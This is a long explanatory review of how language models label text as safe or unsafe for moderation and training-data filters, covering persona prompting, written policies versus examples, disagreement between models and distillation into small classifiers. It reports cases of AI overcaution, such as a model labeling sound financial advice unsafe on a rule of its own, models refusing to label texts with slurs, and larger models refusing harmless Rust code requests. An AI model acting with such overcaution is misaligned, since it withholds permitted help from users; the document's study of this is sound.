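Companies may want to act on these labels differently. The operator of a consumer chatbot might block only harmful content because it doesn't consider asking for it an offense. A company's security team might also want a record of employees who keep asking. If the request and the content share a single "unsafe" label, companies have to treat them the same way.

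Labeling intent and content separately does not settle the dispute over harm reduction, which now affects both labels. If a user asks how to take MDMA with less risk and gets an answer, a labeler who counts drug use itself as the harm marks both intent and content positive, while one who counts only overdoses marks neither.

### One criterion at a time

Separate labels are useful only if labeling models can distinguish the questions. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this with three short criteria: offensive or explicit wording, the author's harmful intent, and practical help, such as a method or steps to copy. Four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) applied each criterion separately to texts from four moderation datasets.

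The datasets had no separate labels for these criteria, so Zhang and colleagues constructed them. They had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, including crude wording, approval of the act described and procedural steps, then used fixed formulas to turn the scores into labels. For example, a text counted as practical help if its harm-theme score was above 3 and its score for either procedural steps or vivid detail was above 4. Five people with research backgrounds in language processing checked 200 texts without seeing the scores. Their majority labels matched the constructed ones 82 percent of the time for wording, 84 percent for intent and 98 percent for practical help.

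Cases where two criteria require different labels are the most telling. A question about how to kill a person and get away with it shows harmful intent but supplies no method, so it should be labeled unsafe for intent and safe for practical help. Llama labeled it unsafe on both. On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, three of the four models got both labels right 99 percent of the time when the correct labels for intent and practical help were the same. When the correct labels differed, the four models got both right only 25 to 31 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from tossing a coin for each label. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, the models got both right 6 to 17 percent of the time when the correct labels differed.

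Models that judge from a general impression of harm would produce this pattern, because they would tend to give the same answer whichever criterion they received. The tested models also flagged too many texts under the wording criterion, including some with mild or joking language, while GPT-5.2 identified only a third of the Civil Comments texts that had harmful intent.

The study is limited by its reference labels, which come from one model's scores and the researchers' choice of cut-offs, although the main results held when they varied the cut-offs. The criteria were also brief, and Zhang and colleagues accept that more explicit instructions might help. That would fit Cisco's results, where newer models given hundreds of lines of rulings agreed closely. Strong models may be able to follow detailed rules but still fall back on their prior sense of harm when the instruction is only a principle.

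### Rules or precedents

A team can also show a model past decisions and have it infer the standard. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with written rules on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The posts were divided equally among random posts, posts that Bluesky had moderated, posts that closely resembled moderated ones but had not been moderated, and posts from verified organizations. Members of the research team labeled every post according to Bluesky's policy, with an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.81.

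In one set of tests, the models received definitions of Bluesky's labels, either alone or with the platform's general principles, its detailed rules and exceptions, or both. The full policy contained 177 rules in about 3,000 words. With only the definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the human labelers did. The detailed rules roughly halved the flag rate and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged posts that are harmful with the share of harmful posts that are flagged.

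In the other set, the models received ten moderated posts for each label and ten safe ones. On random posts, Gemini 3.5, the best performer, reached an F1 of 0.59 with typical examples and 0.60 with the full written policy. These scores are effectively tied, since people had judged only 27 of the 1,000 random posts harmful.

A model can get similar scores with two different prompts and still draw the boundary of harm in different places. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, scored 0.52 with rules and 0.47 with examples. With rules, it caught 67 percent of the harmful posts, and 42 percent of its flags were correct. The examples made it flag posts much more readily, so it caught 92 percent of the harmful ones, but only 31 percent of its flags were correct.

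Examples similar to the post under review worked worse than typical ones because they led the models to flag even more posts. This may be because the closest examples to a harmless but crude joke are crude jokes that Bluesky moderated. Examples also took longer to process than the full policy, and Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times more slowly with them.

A model may not use all of a long policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to cite the rules behind their decisions on moderated posts, and together the two models cited about 60 percent of the rules. When one called a post rude and the other called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. These citations may be justifications after the fact, but they show that the text supported both answers. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better in each disagreement,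 and they agreed little with each other (kappa = 0.27).

Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the detailed rules in their "Bluesky policy" from Hive, a company whose software automates some of the platform's labels. These rules reduced flagging more than any other part of the policy.

Guard models responded less well to a new policy than a general model did. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 on random posts with its own taxonomy and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Llama 4, a general model from the same family, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. A developer who trains a guard on one taxonomy may find it hard to change the boundary later by rewriting the prompt.

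### Labeling in character

Some researchers give the labeling model a persona, such as a young woman or a conservative voter, hoping to get a wider range of views without recruiting the people who hold them.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle et al., 2025) tested how political personas affect a model's hate speech labels. Six models answered a political questionnaire as 200,000 invented people, and the researchers kept the personas with the most extreme answers. Llama 3.1 70B then used these personas to label 10,000 statements. Its accuracy averaged 78.3 percent with a persona and was 78.0 percent without one, but the share of statements it flagged as hate speech ranged from 31.5 percent for authoritarian-right personas to 36.7 percent for libertarian-left ones. The left-wing personas caught more hate speech but also raised more false alarms, and the two effects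 largely canceled out in the accuracy figure.

The personas also flagged a larger share of attacks on their own political side. Civelli and colleagues used 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which the dataset classed as hateful. With a left-wing persona, the same model flagged 70 percent of the attacks on liberals and 63 percent of those on right-wingers. With a right-wing persona, it flagged 51 percent and 76 percent. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B didn't show this pattern, and its left-wing personas flagged more attacks on every group.

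Estimates of how much personas affect labels vary widely. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested personas based on the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Qwen2.5-7B labeled 63 percent of about 20,000 tweets differently under two personas that differed in a single trait. This is close to a worst case, because it was the largest gap between any two personas for a small model, and the tweets were all either hateful or offensive, which are difficult to tell apart. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) found high agreement between demographic personas in three models and concluded that the models resist strong steering.

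A persona may change a model's labels without bringing them closer to the views of the people it represents. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the distribution of each model's ratings with that of real annotators from the group named in the prompt. It covered 23 open models, which rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on a five-point scale. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and falls more the further apart the ratings are on the scale.

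When instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests, as chatbots are) rated offensiveness, telling them to answer as a Black annotator lowered their similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30 percent of the ratings one step further from theirs. Black annotators had rated comments slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the persona of a woman still raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models' ratings reflected a stereotype of who takes offense. When given personas, models without instruction tuning moved closer to every group, so instruction tuning seems to be at least part of the cause.

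These were ratings of offensiveness rather than safety labels, and all the texts were in English. Still, a company that adds a minority persona to its labeling prompt could get labels that match the minority less well than before. Yang and colleagues likewise found that simulated personas failed to match their real counterparts, even though the personas improved accuracy on hate speech.

### Reasons that do not fit the form

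Real raters also have reasons that a label leaves out. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) at Google Research and Google DeepMind asked 637 people to rate a set of 1,000 AI-made images for harm, each shown with the prompt that had produced it. Raters scored how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and chose reasons such as violence, sexual content or stereotypes. They also left 5,372 optional comments.

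One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Twenty-eight raters gave violence as a reason for harm, and four chose "not harmful". In the comments, some raters said they saw a man covered in blood, while others said they understood that it was paint but thought other people would mistake it for blood. The label "violent" doesn't distinguish raters who were disturbed from those who expected other people to make that mistake.

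Many raters judged the prompt as well as the image, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." The form had no way to record this difference between intent and content. Raters also treated technical faults as signs of harm, and one took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain". Raters mentioned fear in 233 comments. Nearly half of those concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that raters had marked as not harmful.

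Raters scored harm to themselves and harm to others separately, on a scale from 0 to 4. White raters gave an average of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while Black raters gave 1.09 and 1.23. The two groups were fairly close on harm to others but further apart on harm to themselves, a difference that an ordinary safe-or-unsafe label would miss. If the guideline's only question is "is this harmful?", each rater has to choose whether to judge harm to themselves or to others.

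Commenting was optional. A third of the raters wrote no comments and 90 people wrote more than 20 each, so the counts do not show how common each reason was. But the comments show that raters use reasons the form leaves out. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify moral language and found it in about a quarter of the comments. Comments about purity, a moral concern linked to disgust, were associated with higher harm ratings and more disagreement between raters. Feinberg would have classed much of that disgust as offense, but the form had a scale only for harm.

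## What the labeling model adds of its own

Even a 300-line definition leaves some texts undecided, and the labeling model still has to label them. It produces a label the same way it produces any other text, by estimating which words are likely to come next. After a labeling prompt, the main candidates are "safe" and "unsafe", and anything in the model's training can affect which is more likely.

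A model first learns from a huge body of text, so how people write about drugs online may affect how it labels a post about drugs. Its developer then gives it safety training with examples of requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. The developer's policies determine what those examples contain. A model that has learned to refuse questions about drug doses might label the forum post about double-strength MDMA unsafe even under a definition that permits harm reduction advice. Policies affect a model mostly through its safety training, so outsiders can rarely separate the effects of the two.

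### Seven systems and no definition

One way to find a model's default standard is to ask it to label text without giving it a definition. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven hate speech detection systems on about 1.3 million sentences. Four were general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and their prompt deliberately included no definition or examples of hate speech. The other three were moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, which are online services that score text against the company's own categories, and Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. These three have a built-in standard, so only the general models had to supply their own.

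Fasching and Lelkes generated the sentences from a template. Each of the 958,500 hateful sentences began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, added a hostile phrase and usually ended with a call to exclude or harm the group. They also included nearly 380,000 neutral or positive sentences to test for false alarms.

Mistral's endpoint gave the hateful sentences the highest average score, 0.943 out of 1, followed by Mistral Large at 0.797. GPT-4o was second to last at 0.569, and Perspective was last at 0.514. Scores varied more for groups defined by education, interests or class (standard deviations of 0.311, 0.311 and 0.296) than for groups defined by race (0.231) or sexual orientation (0.194). For sentences about "woke people", Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's averaged 0.417.

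A definition could have settled much of this. Many definitions of hate speech, including the one Fasching and Lelkes use in their paper, cover only attacks based on protected characteristics such as race or gender. Under that definition, even a nasty insult to woke people may not be hate speech. The general models were given no guidance on whether such groups counted, and they seem to have applied different standards.

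Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02. Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1, partly because they reacted to the group mentioned regardless of what the sentence said about it. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Both results are defensible, because praising Klan members can endorse what they stand for, but the sentences themselves attack nobody. Scores also differed for sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". With slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142.

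These scores are not on the same scale. An endpoint's score is its confidence that a text breaks a rule, whereas a general model generates a rating when asked for one. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that Mistral's endpoint flags texts that score above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags them from about 0.40, so a text that scored 0.5 on both would be flagged only by OpenAI's. The gap between two average scores may therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between the labels. Mistral Large also refused to score many sentences that contained slurs, which makes its averages hard to interpret.

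Real hate speech also contains irony, coded terms and context that these template sentences lack. All the sentences were in English, and the companies have since released newer models. The study has no human ratings, so there is no way to know from it which system was closer to anyone's judgment. The two researchers have begun that comparison, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. They have shown that the choice of system can change the result a great deal when the text stays the same, but they can't determine from this design whether training data, safety training or company policy is responsible.

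### Violence and financial advice

Disagreement between labeling models depends on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini answer 356 questions. Some 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions such as whether to hire someone. The other 56 concerned violence, extremism, self-harm and similar subjects. Six labeling models then judged, yes or no, whether each response refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of cultural cues.

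The six models' judgments of whether the English responses were safe had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 for the violent subjects and −0.04 for regulated advice. The negative alpha means that the models agreed slightly less than chance would predict, even though their raw agreement on regulated advice was 74 percent.

An alpha near zero could come from six models guessing at random, or from one model consistently applying a different rule from the rest. Suppose five models call every response safe and the sixth calls four out of five unsafe. Raw agreement is then 73 percent and alpha is about −0.15, close to the published figures. Something like this seems to have happened. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other models mostly labeled it safe.

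Haiku's labels thus followed a rule about what chatbots may do, even where the advice might have been sound. The rule could come from Anthropic's policies through safety training, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test this. A labeling model with the same rule would probably label dosing advice from a chatbot as unsafe, whether or not the advice prevents overdoses.

Agreement was higher on violence partly because GPT-4o Mini refused most of those requests or replied with standard disclaimers. The labeling models were therefore often judging a refusal, which is easy to recognize. They might have agreed less about a detailed answer on self-defense.

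Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested whether each model's labels stayed the same across languages. They used Google Translate to put the questions and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. A model that judges only the meaning should give all six versions the same label. On the violent subjects, alpha for a model's safety labels across languages ranged from 0.37 for Command A to 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On regulated advice, it ranged from 0.09 for Command A to 0.58 for Haiku. GPT-4o Mini, which had written the responses, gave them all the same safety label in every language, so alpha could not be calculated for it. In one case, Gemini labeled the Hindi version of a response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labeled the English version safe even though it lacked them too.

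Rewording the advice in English also changed some labels. GPT-4o Mini rewrote each response in ten ways, such as more formally, more briefly or with the verdict first. Gemini's safety labels matched across versions only 78 percent of the time and Haiku's 85 percent, while the other four models' labels matched at least 97 percent. However, two of the ten rewrites made the endorsement stronger or more cautious, and a labeling model could reasonably label those versions differently, because someone who hears "you should buy this" may act differently from someone who hears "this may suit you".

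No person checked which labels were right, and machine translation may have changed the meaning of some responses. The published agreement figures for regulated advice in French and Farsi are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. In the other languages, though, alpha for safety is also at or just below zero.

### Three readings of one document

Giving every model the same detailed text doesn't remove these differences. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The three then judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Agreement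 among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labelers), was 0.42.

One user requested a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The response listed many other topics and left those two out. o3 labeled the response compliant with the Model Spec on the grounds that it contained nothing false. Claude flagged it on the grounds that deliberately omitting well-established theories made it less accurate. The two models applied the Model Spec's factual accuracy requirement differently.

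o3 was sometimes stricter than Claude. When another user asked for a bank's loan-approval algorithm, the response gave a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted it, while o3 flagged it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. A developer couldn't correct for such differences by making one model more lenient across the board, because each is stricter on different questions. o3 also showed little sign of favoring its own company's models, since it flagged nearly as many responses as Gemini did.

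The researchers checked the disagreements and attribute most to interpretation and few to oversights. They had designed the requests to force a choice between two legitimate values, so ordinary conversations would probably produce more agreement. The Model Spec also covers much more than harm. Cisco's long constitutions, each covering a single category, narrowed the gap between models much further.

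### When the labeler has guardrails of its own

Safety training affects labels most visibly when a model refuses to label. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages and English. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol to judge chatbots' responses to these prompts, partly because some other candidates blocked the material they were supposed to judge. They had already chosen Grok 3 to write the scenarios, partly because other models' safety mechanisms sometimes blocked sensitive topics.

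Blocked labels are a problem because they aren't spread evenly. In the hate speech study, the sentences Mistral Large refused to label contained slurs. If a team counts each refusal as "unsafe", a post that quotes a slur to condemn it gets flagged. If the team drops those texts, the filter has few examples for learning to tell such posts from hate speech. Either way, the labeling model's developer influences the filter even when the model gives no label.

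Safety training may also shift the labels a model does give. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) examined whether models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too quick to find hate speech in indirect remarks. Safety training may not always push models in that direction. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found errors both ways in three small open models. Mistral labeled 60.4 percent of non-hateful tweets as hate speech. Zephyr, a chat model trained heavily on rankings of better and worse answers, missed 72.9 percent of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1 percent of inoffensive ones.

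Kotte's results also show that a model can match the human flag rate while mislabeling many tweets. Zephyr flagged 43.0 percent of tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the human labels, but it missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 percent of the rest. The shares matched because the two kinds of error cancelled out. Kotte tried adding language about safety and fairness to the prompt, describing the model as a labeling function, and letting it reason first, but none of these helped consistently. The models differ in their original training data as well as their later training, so Kotte doesn't claim that safety training caused the errors.

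Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, looked for a link between a model's guardrails and its labels. An earlier study had ranked Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon by how often they refused to complete questions such as "Why are older men". Rogers and Zhang had the same four models label posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social network, as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. Experts had found most of the posts pro-Russian, but every model labeled most of them neutral. The more often a model had refused in the earlier study, the more it leaned toward "neutral".

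Two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance about once in 24 tries, so the result is suggestive. But the differences in labeling were small, even though Falcon readily completed offensive stereotypes and Llama 2 refused most of them. If guardrails were the main cause, Falcon's labels would probably have stood out more. Labeling stance toward a war is also different from labeling harm, although a model that plays down hostility in one task could well do so in the other.

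### Ideological bias and safety alignment

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared more heavily aligned models with "uncensored" ones, which have little safety training and which some people favor in the hope that they will label more objectively. The aligned models detected hate speech more accurately, at 69.0 percent against 64.1 percent, and changed their labels less when the prompt gave them a political persona.

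The published abstract of Selvaganapathy and Nasim's study describes an association. It attributes the differences to "censorship-as-deployed", meaning the models as people actually use them, rather than to safety alignment in isolation. This caution is sensible, because two finished models can differ in their base model, size and other training as well as in their alignment. The 2025 preprint called safety alignment a "strong ideological anchor", a phrase the published abstract drops, which comes close to saying that safety training fixes a model's political outlook. The preprint also reported a much larger gap in accuracy (78.7 percent against 64.1).

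A model that gives the same labels whether the prompt calls it a socialist or a conservative is not necessarily neutral, because its own harm boundary may still favor somebody. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that accuracy differed sharply depending on which group a text targeted. All the models handled irony poorly. They were also overconfident, so a model's stated confidence won't reliably identify the doubtful labels.

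Training copies of the same model differently and comparing their labels would show what safety training does by itself. Azime and colleagues did something close to this while trying to improve small models. They trained Tiny Aya Earth to refuse unsafe prompts and answer safe ones normally. Although the training data contained no safety labels, the model's F1 at labeling African-language prompts as safe or unsafe rose from 0.755 to 0.868. A second small model improved from 0.418 to 0.820 on the English versions, but became worse at naming the category of harm.

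This is the best evidence that teaching a model when to refuse also changes how it labels. It comes from two small models, and the same process generated the training and test prompts, which probably helped produce the effect. For large commercial models, the effect is still inferred from comparisons between products that differ in many ways.

Moderation endpoints exist to apply company policy, so policy certainly shapes their labels. For general models, the role of policy is a guess based on explanations like Haiku's, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced the label. The evidence for the influence of training data is also indirect. In AfriGuard, the only open models that labeled African-language prompts slightly better than the English versions had received extra training on African languages. They may have understood the prompts better without having learned a different view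 of harm.

### Whether a better model would help

Newer models make fewer plain mistakes. The 2026 commercial models that Azime and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, missed less harm and raised fewer false alarms than most guard models and open models. Choosing among ten categories of harm was harder, and the best of these commercial models reached an F1 of only about 0.59. Some of those errors may be reasonable readings, because the human labelers had to pick only the most obvious category even when several applied.

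A recent model can still lean consistently in one direction. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 Mini labeled 7,838 texts that people had already labeled for hate speech, and 13.6 percent of its labels differed from theirs. It labeled 748 texts hateful that people had labeled non-hateful, but only 270 texts non-hateful that people had labeled hateful. A filter trained on its labels would learn a stricter boundary than one trained on the human labels. The comparison doesn't show which boundary is better.

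Accuracy against one set of labels also can't show whether a model is following the definition or happens to agree with it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) has a better test, in which a model judges the same image under two policies that require opposite decisions and gets credit only if both answers are right. One could do the same with the forum post, using Llama Guard's definition and one based on HealthLink BC's approach. A model that answers "unsafe" both times is applying its own default regardless of the definition in the prompt.

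Current models still have trouble applying a policy that departs from what they learned in training. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading models and five guard models that accept custom policies, and concluded that they "remain far from reliable". They did worst when rules depended on one another or when the policy introduced new concepts. A harm reduction service that defined "safer use" in its own way would be asking a model to apply such a concept.

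One result suggests that training a model to follow policies can make up for a good deal of size. *AdaGuard* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to apply whatever policy it receives, and the model reached an F1 of 0.882 on policies it had not seen in training. Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters and no such training, reached 0.888. *AdaGuard* also supplied the test set, which may have favored its model.

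Larger models may even have more coherent defaults. In the persona experiments by Civelli and colleagues, personas with similar politics gave more similar labels as the models got larger, so a larger model seems to reproduce an ideology more faithfully once the prompt evokes it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found another example in how models answer users. Some larger models refused to write code that used "unsafe", a normal feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller versions correctly treated the request as harmless.

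A model that followed every definition would still need a default for cases the definition leaves open, such as dosing advice under a ban on "encouraging" drug use. Better models might agree on an answer, but that agreement could come from similar training. The four models in the Weibo study gave different labels to many individual posts, yet all four labeled most of the collection neutral. A team that compared only the totals would have had no reason to consult the experts who disagreed.

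## How labels become a trained filter

A large labeling model is usually too slow and expensive to run on every page of a training corpus or every message to a chatbot, so developers have it label a sample of texts, then train a much smaller filter to reproduce the labels. This process is called distillation. The labeling model is called the teacher, and the filter is called the student.

### From a sample to a filter

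*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) shows most of the choices involved in turning labels into a trained filter. The recipe is meant to produce chatbot prompt filters that can run on an ordinary computer processor.

1. They collected about 97,000 prompts from public datasets.
2. The teacher, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, labeled each prompt safe or unsafe and gave the unsafe ones a category. This took about eight hours.
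3. They trained several students on these labels, ranging from a simple word-counting model to a language model with half a billion parameters.
4. Each student gave a prompt a score from 0 to 1 for each of seven categories of harm. They set the threshold at 0.5, so a prompt counted as unsafe if any score was higher.
5. They ran the students on new prompts. DistilBERT, a student with 66 million parameters, took about 24 milliseconds per prompt.

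Only step 2 uses the written definition. Students like DistilBERT never receive it, so they learn only as much of it as the teacher's labels convey.

### What the student learns

Training adjusts the student to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. If the teacher labeled a text unsafe and the student gives it a score of s, the penalty is −log s. If the teacher labeled it safe, the penalty is −log(1 − s). For a text labeled unsafe, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6.

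Suppose the training set contains 100 posts so similar to the forum post about double-strength MDMA that the student can't tell them apart, and the teacher labels 70 of them unsafe. The student has to give all 100 the same score, so its average penalty is:

average penalty = −0.7 log s − 0.3 log(1 − s)

The penalty is lowest where 0.7/s = 0.3/(1 − s), which gives s = 0.7. In general, if the teacher labels a kind of text unsafe with probability q, the student's best score for that kind of text is q.

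This calculation doesn't depend on whether the posts are harmful, so the best score is still 0.7 even if 80 out of 100 nurses would call them safe. The score estimates how likely the teacher is to output "unsafe", not how likely a post is to be harmful.

Developers often change the penalty because unsafe examples are rare. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues weighted unsafe labels by up to a factor of 12, with the largest weights for the rarest categories. If the teacher labels a text unsafe with probability q, and unsafe labels have weight w, the student's best score for that text is wq / (wq + 1 − q). Self-harm had only about 1,300 examples, which gives a weight of roughly 8 by their formula. At that weight, an ideal student's score reaches 0.5 when q is only about 11 percent. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 can therefore flag texts that the teacher would usually label safe.

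When da Cruz Filho and colleagues removed the weights from one small student model, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 49 to 26 percent. But the weights also change what counts as harmful, and someone who read only the written definition would not know about them.

### Random errors and consistent ones

A teacher also makes mistakes by the standard of its own definition. How much they matter depends on whether they follow a pattern.

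Suppose a labeler who applied the definition as intended would label a kind of text unsafe with probability p. Then suppose that each label flips with probability e, whatever the text is about. The probability that the student sees an unsafe label is:

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 30 percent of labels flip, then q = 0.3 + 0.4p. A text with p = 0.6 moves to 0.54, and one with p = 0.4 moves to 0.46, so each stays on its original side of 0.5. The ideal boundary doesn't move at any flip rate below 50 percent, although the student needs more examples to find it. But the 30 percent flip rate compresses all the ideal scores into the range from 0.3 to 0.7, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would flag nothing.

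A consistent error has a different effect. Suppose the definition permits harm reduction advice, but the teacher labels every post like the running example unsafe. The table shows the probability that most of the labels on such posts are wrong.

| Similar posts in the training set | Random flips of 30 percent | Consistent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 11 | 8% | 100% |
| 101 | 0.001% | 100% |

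More data corrects the teacher's random errors but makes the student better at reproducing a consistent one, such as labeling advice on drug doses and tablet testing unsafe. If the training data contains only one post with such advice, the student's score depends mostly on other posts about drugs, some of which the teacher labeled safe. With 101 of these posts, the student can learn that the advice predicts an unsafe label, and then flag similar advice in quite different words.

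In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta showed that machine learning can tolerate unreliable labels from human annotators if the disagreement looks like random noise. When the disagreement follows a pattern, a model trained on the labels learns it along with the real patterns, and its test scores look better than they should. This is a problem for the rule of thumb that a kappa of 0.8 makes data fit for use, because kappa doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements follow a pattern.

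Real labeling errors usually follow a pattern. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats them as structured and predictable, and describes random flips as a simplifying assumption that researchers make because they understand the real causes poorly. Filters can also affect some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. A list of banned words removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. For a classifier trained on toxic comments, the figures were 0.9 percent for women and 0.3 percent for men. Not all of these removals were mistakes, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. None of the seven filters used a labeling model, so these unequal effects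 can occur without distillation.

A team can correct a consistent labeling error if it has another source of information. For example, Llama Guard 3 often failed to flag personal data in a dataset made up entirely of invented personal records. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues knew what the dataset contained, so they added the missing category to all 1,711 rows. This kind of correction is harder for forum posts about safer drug use, which rarely come with a record of the right label.

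### Scoring 600 billion tokens

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used distillation to sort the web text on which they trained a small language model. They prompted a labeling model to score each text from 0 to 5. A text scores 0 only if it suits all audiences, including children, and does not refer to illegal activities. Mild medical advice without a disclaimer scores 2, detailed references to illegal activities score 4, and instructions for illegal or harmful actions score 5. The labeling model has to give the highest score that applies, so the forum post would probably get a 4 or a 5. The scale combines injury, offense and suitability for children in a single number.

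The abstract of the paper by Maini and colleagues describes a filter trained on 10,000 examples labeled by GPT-4. Elsewhere the paper attributes the labels to GPT-4o-mini and, in one place, to experts. An appendix lists a larger training mixture that includes posts from the forum 4chan. The researchers trained a small classifier on the labels and also had a general model, Qwen 2.5-7B, score texts with the same prompt. They gave each text the higher of the two scores. They applied the filter to 600 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

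Taking the higher of the two models' scores makes the filter strict. In a test sample, the teacher had scored 2,548 texts as 0, or fully safe. The small classifier scored 191 of these above 0, Qwen 621, and the two combined 671, or 26 percent. The combination missed only about 5 percent of the texts that the teacher had scored above 0. But about three in five of the texts it scored above 0 had a teacher score of 0, because such texts were so common in the sample. Maini and colleagues accepted this because they mainly wanted to keep unsafe text out of the safest group. If the sample were representative of the corpus and texts were of equal length, the filter would move about 134 billion tokens out of that group, contrary to the teacher's labels.

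Much smaller errors can matter too if they are consistent. Suppose, as a purely hypothetical figure, that the teacher's errors lead a filter to remove 0.1 percent of the corpus by mistake:

0.001 × 600 billion = 600 million tokens

That is about 600,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. If the errors are random, every topic loses about one page in a thousand, and the next model learns almost the same things as it would have without the errors. If the errors are consistent, the 600,000 pages could include nearly everything in the corpus about safer drug use. The overall error rate is 0.1 percent in both cases, so measuring it would not distinguish them.

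Maini and colleagues had a good reason not to delete every text scored above 0. After some further training on math problems, a model trained on all the data complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, while one trained only on texts scored 0 complied with 43.8 percent. They suggest that the second model had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. They therefore had a language model rewrite texts scored 1 to 3 as educational material, which lowered the compliance rate to 33.6 percent. They also turned texts scored 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, which lowered the rate further.

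Under this design, a labeling error can add a refusal to the training data as well as remove a page. If the forum post scores 4, the next model may learn from a dialogue in which someone asks how to take MDMA more safely and the assistant declines to answer.

### Discussing a topic or promoting it

A filter can keep more useful pages if its labels distinguish discussion of a harmful topic from promotion of it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Microsoft researchers Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) label web pages as safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories of harm. A news report about a terrorist attack is topical, and a page endorsing the attack is toxic.

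Two experts labeled 491 pages, with agreement of 0.77 by Krippendorff's alpha, and the team used such pages to develop a prompt for GPT-4o. GPT-4o then labeled 3 million pages from three large web collections. The team took 253,000 training examples from these labels for HarmFormer, a student model with 149 million parameters.

In FineWeb, a widely used collection of web pages, GPT-4o labeled 3.9 percent of pages toxic and 10.6 percent topical. A filter that removed both groups would remove nearly four times as many pages as one that removed only the toxic group.

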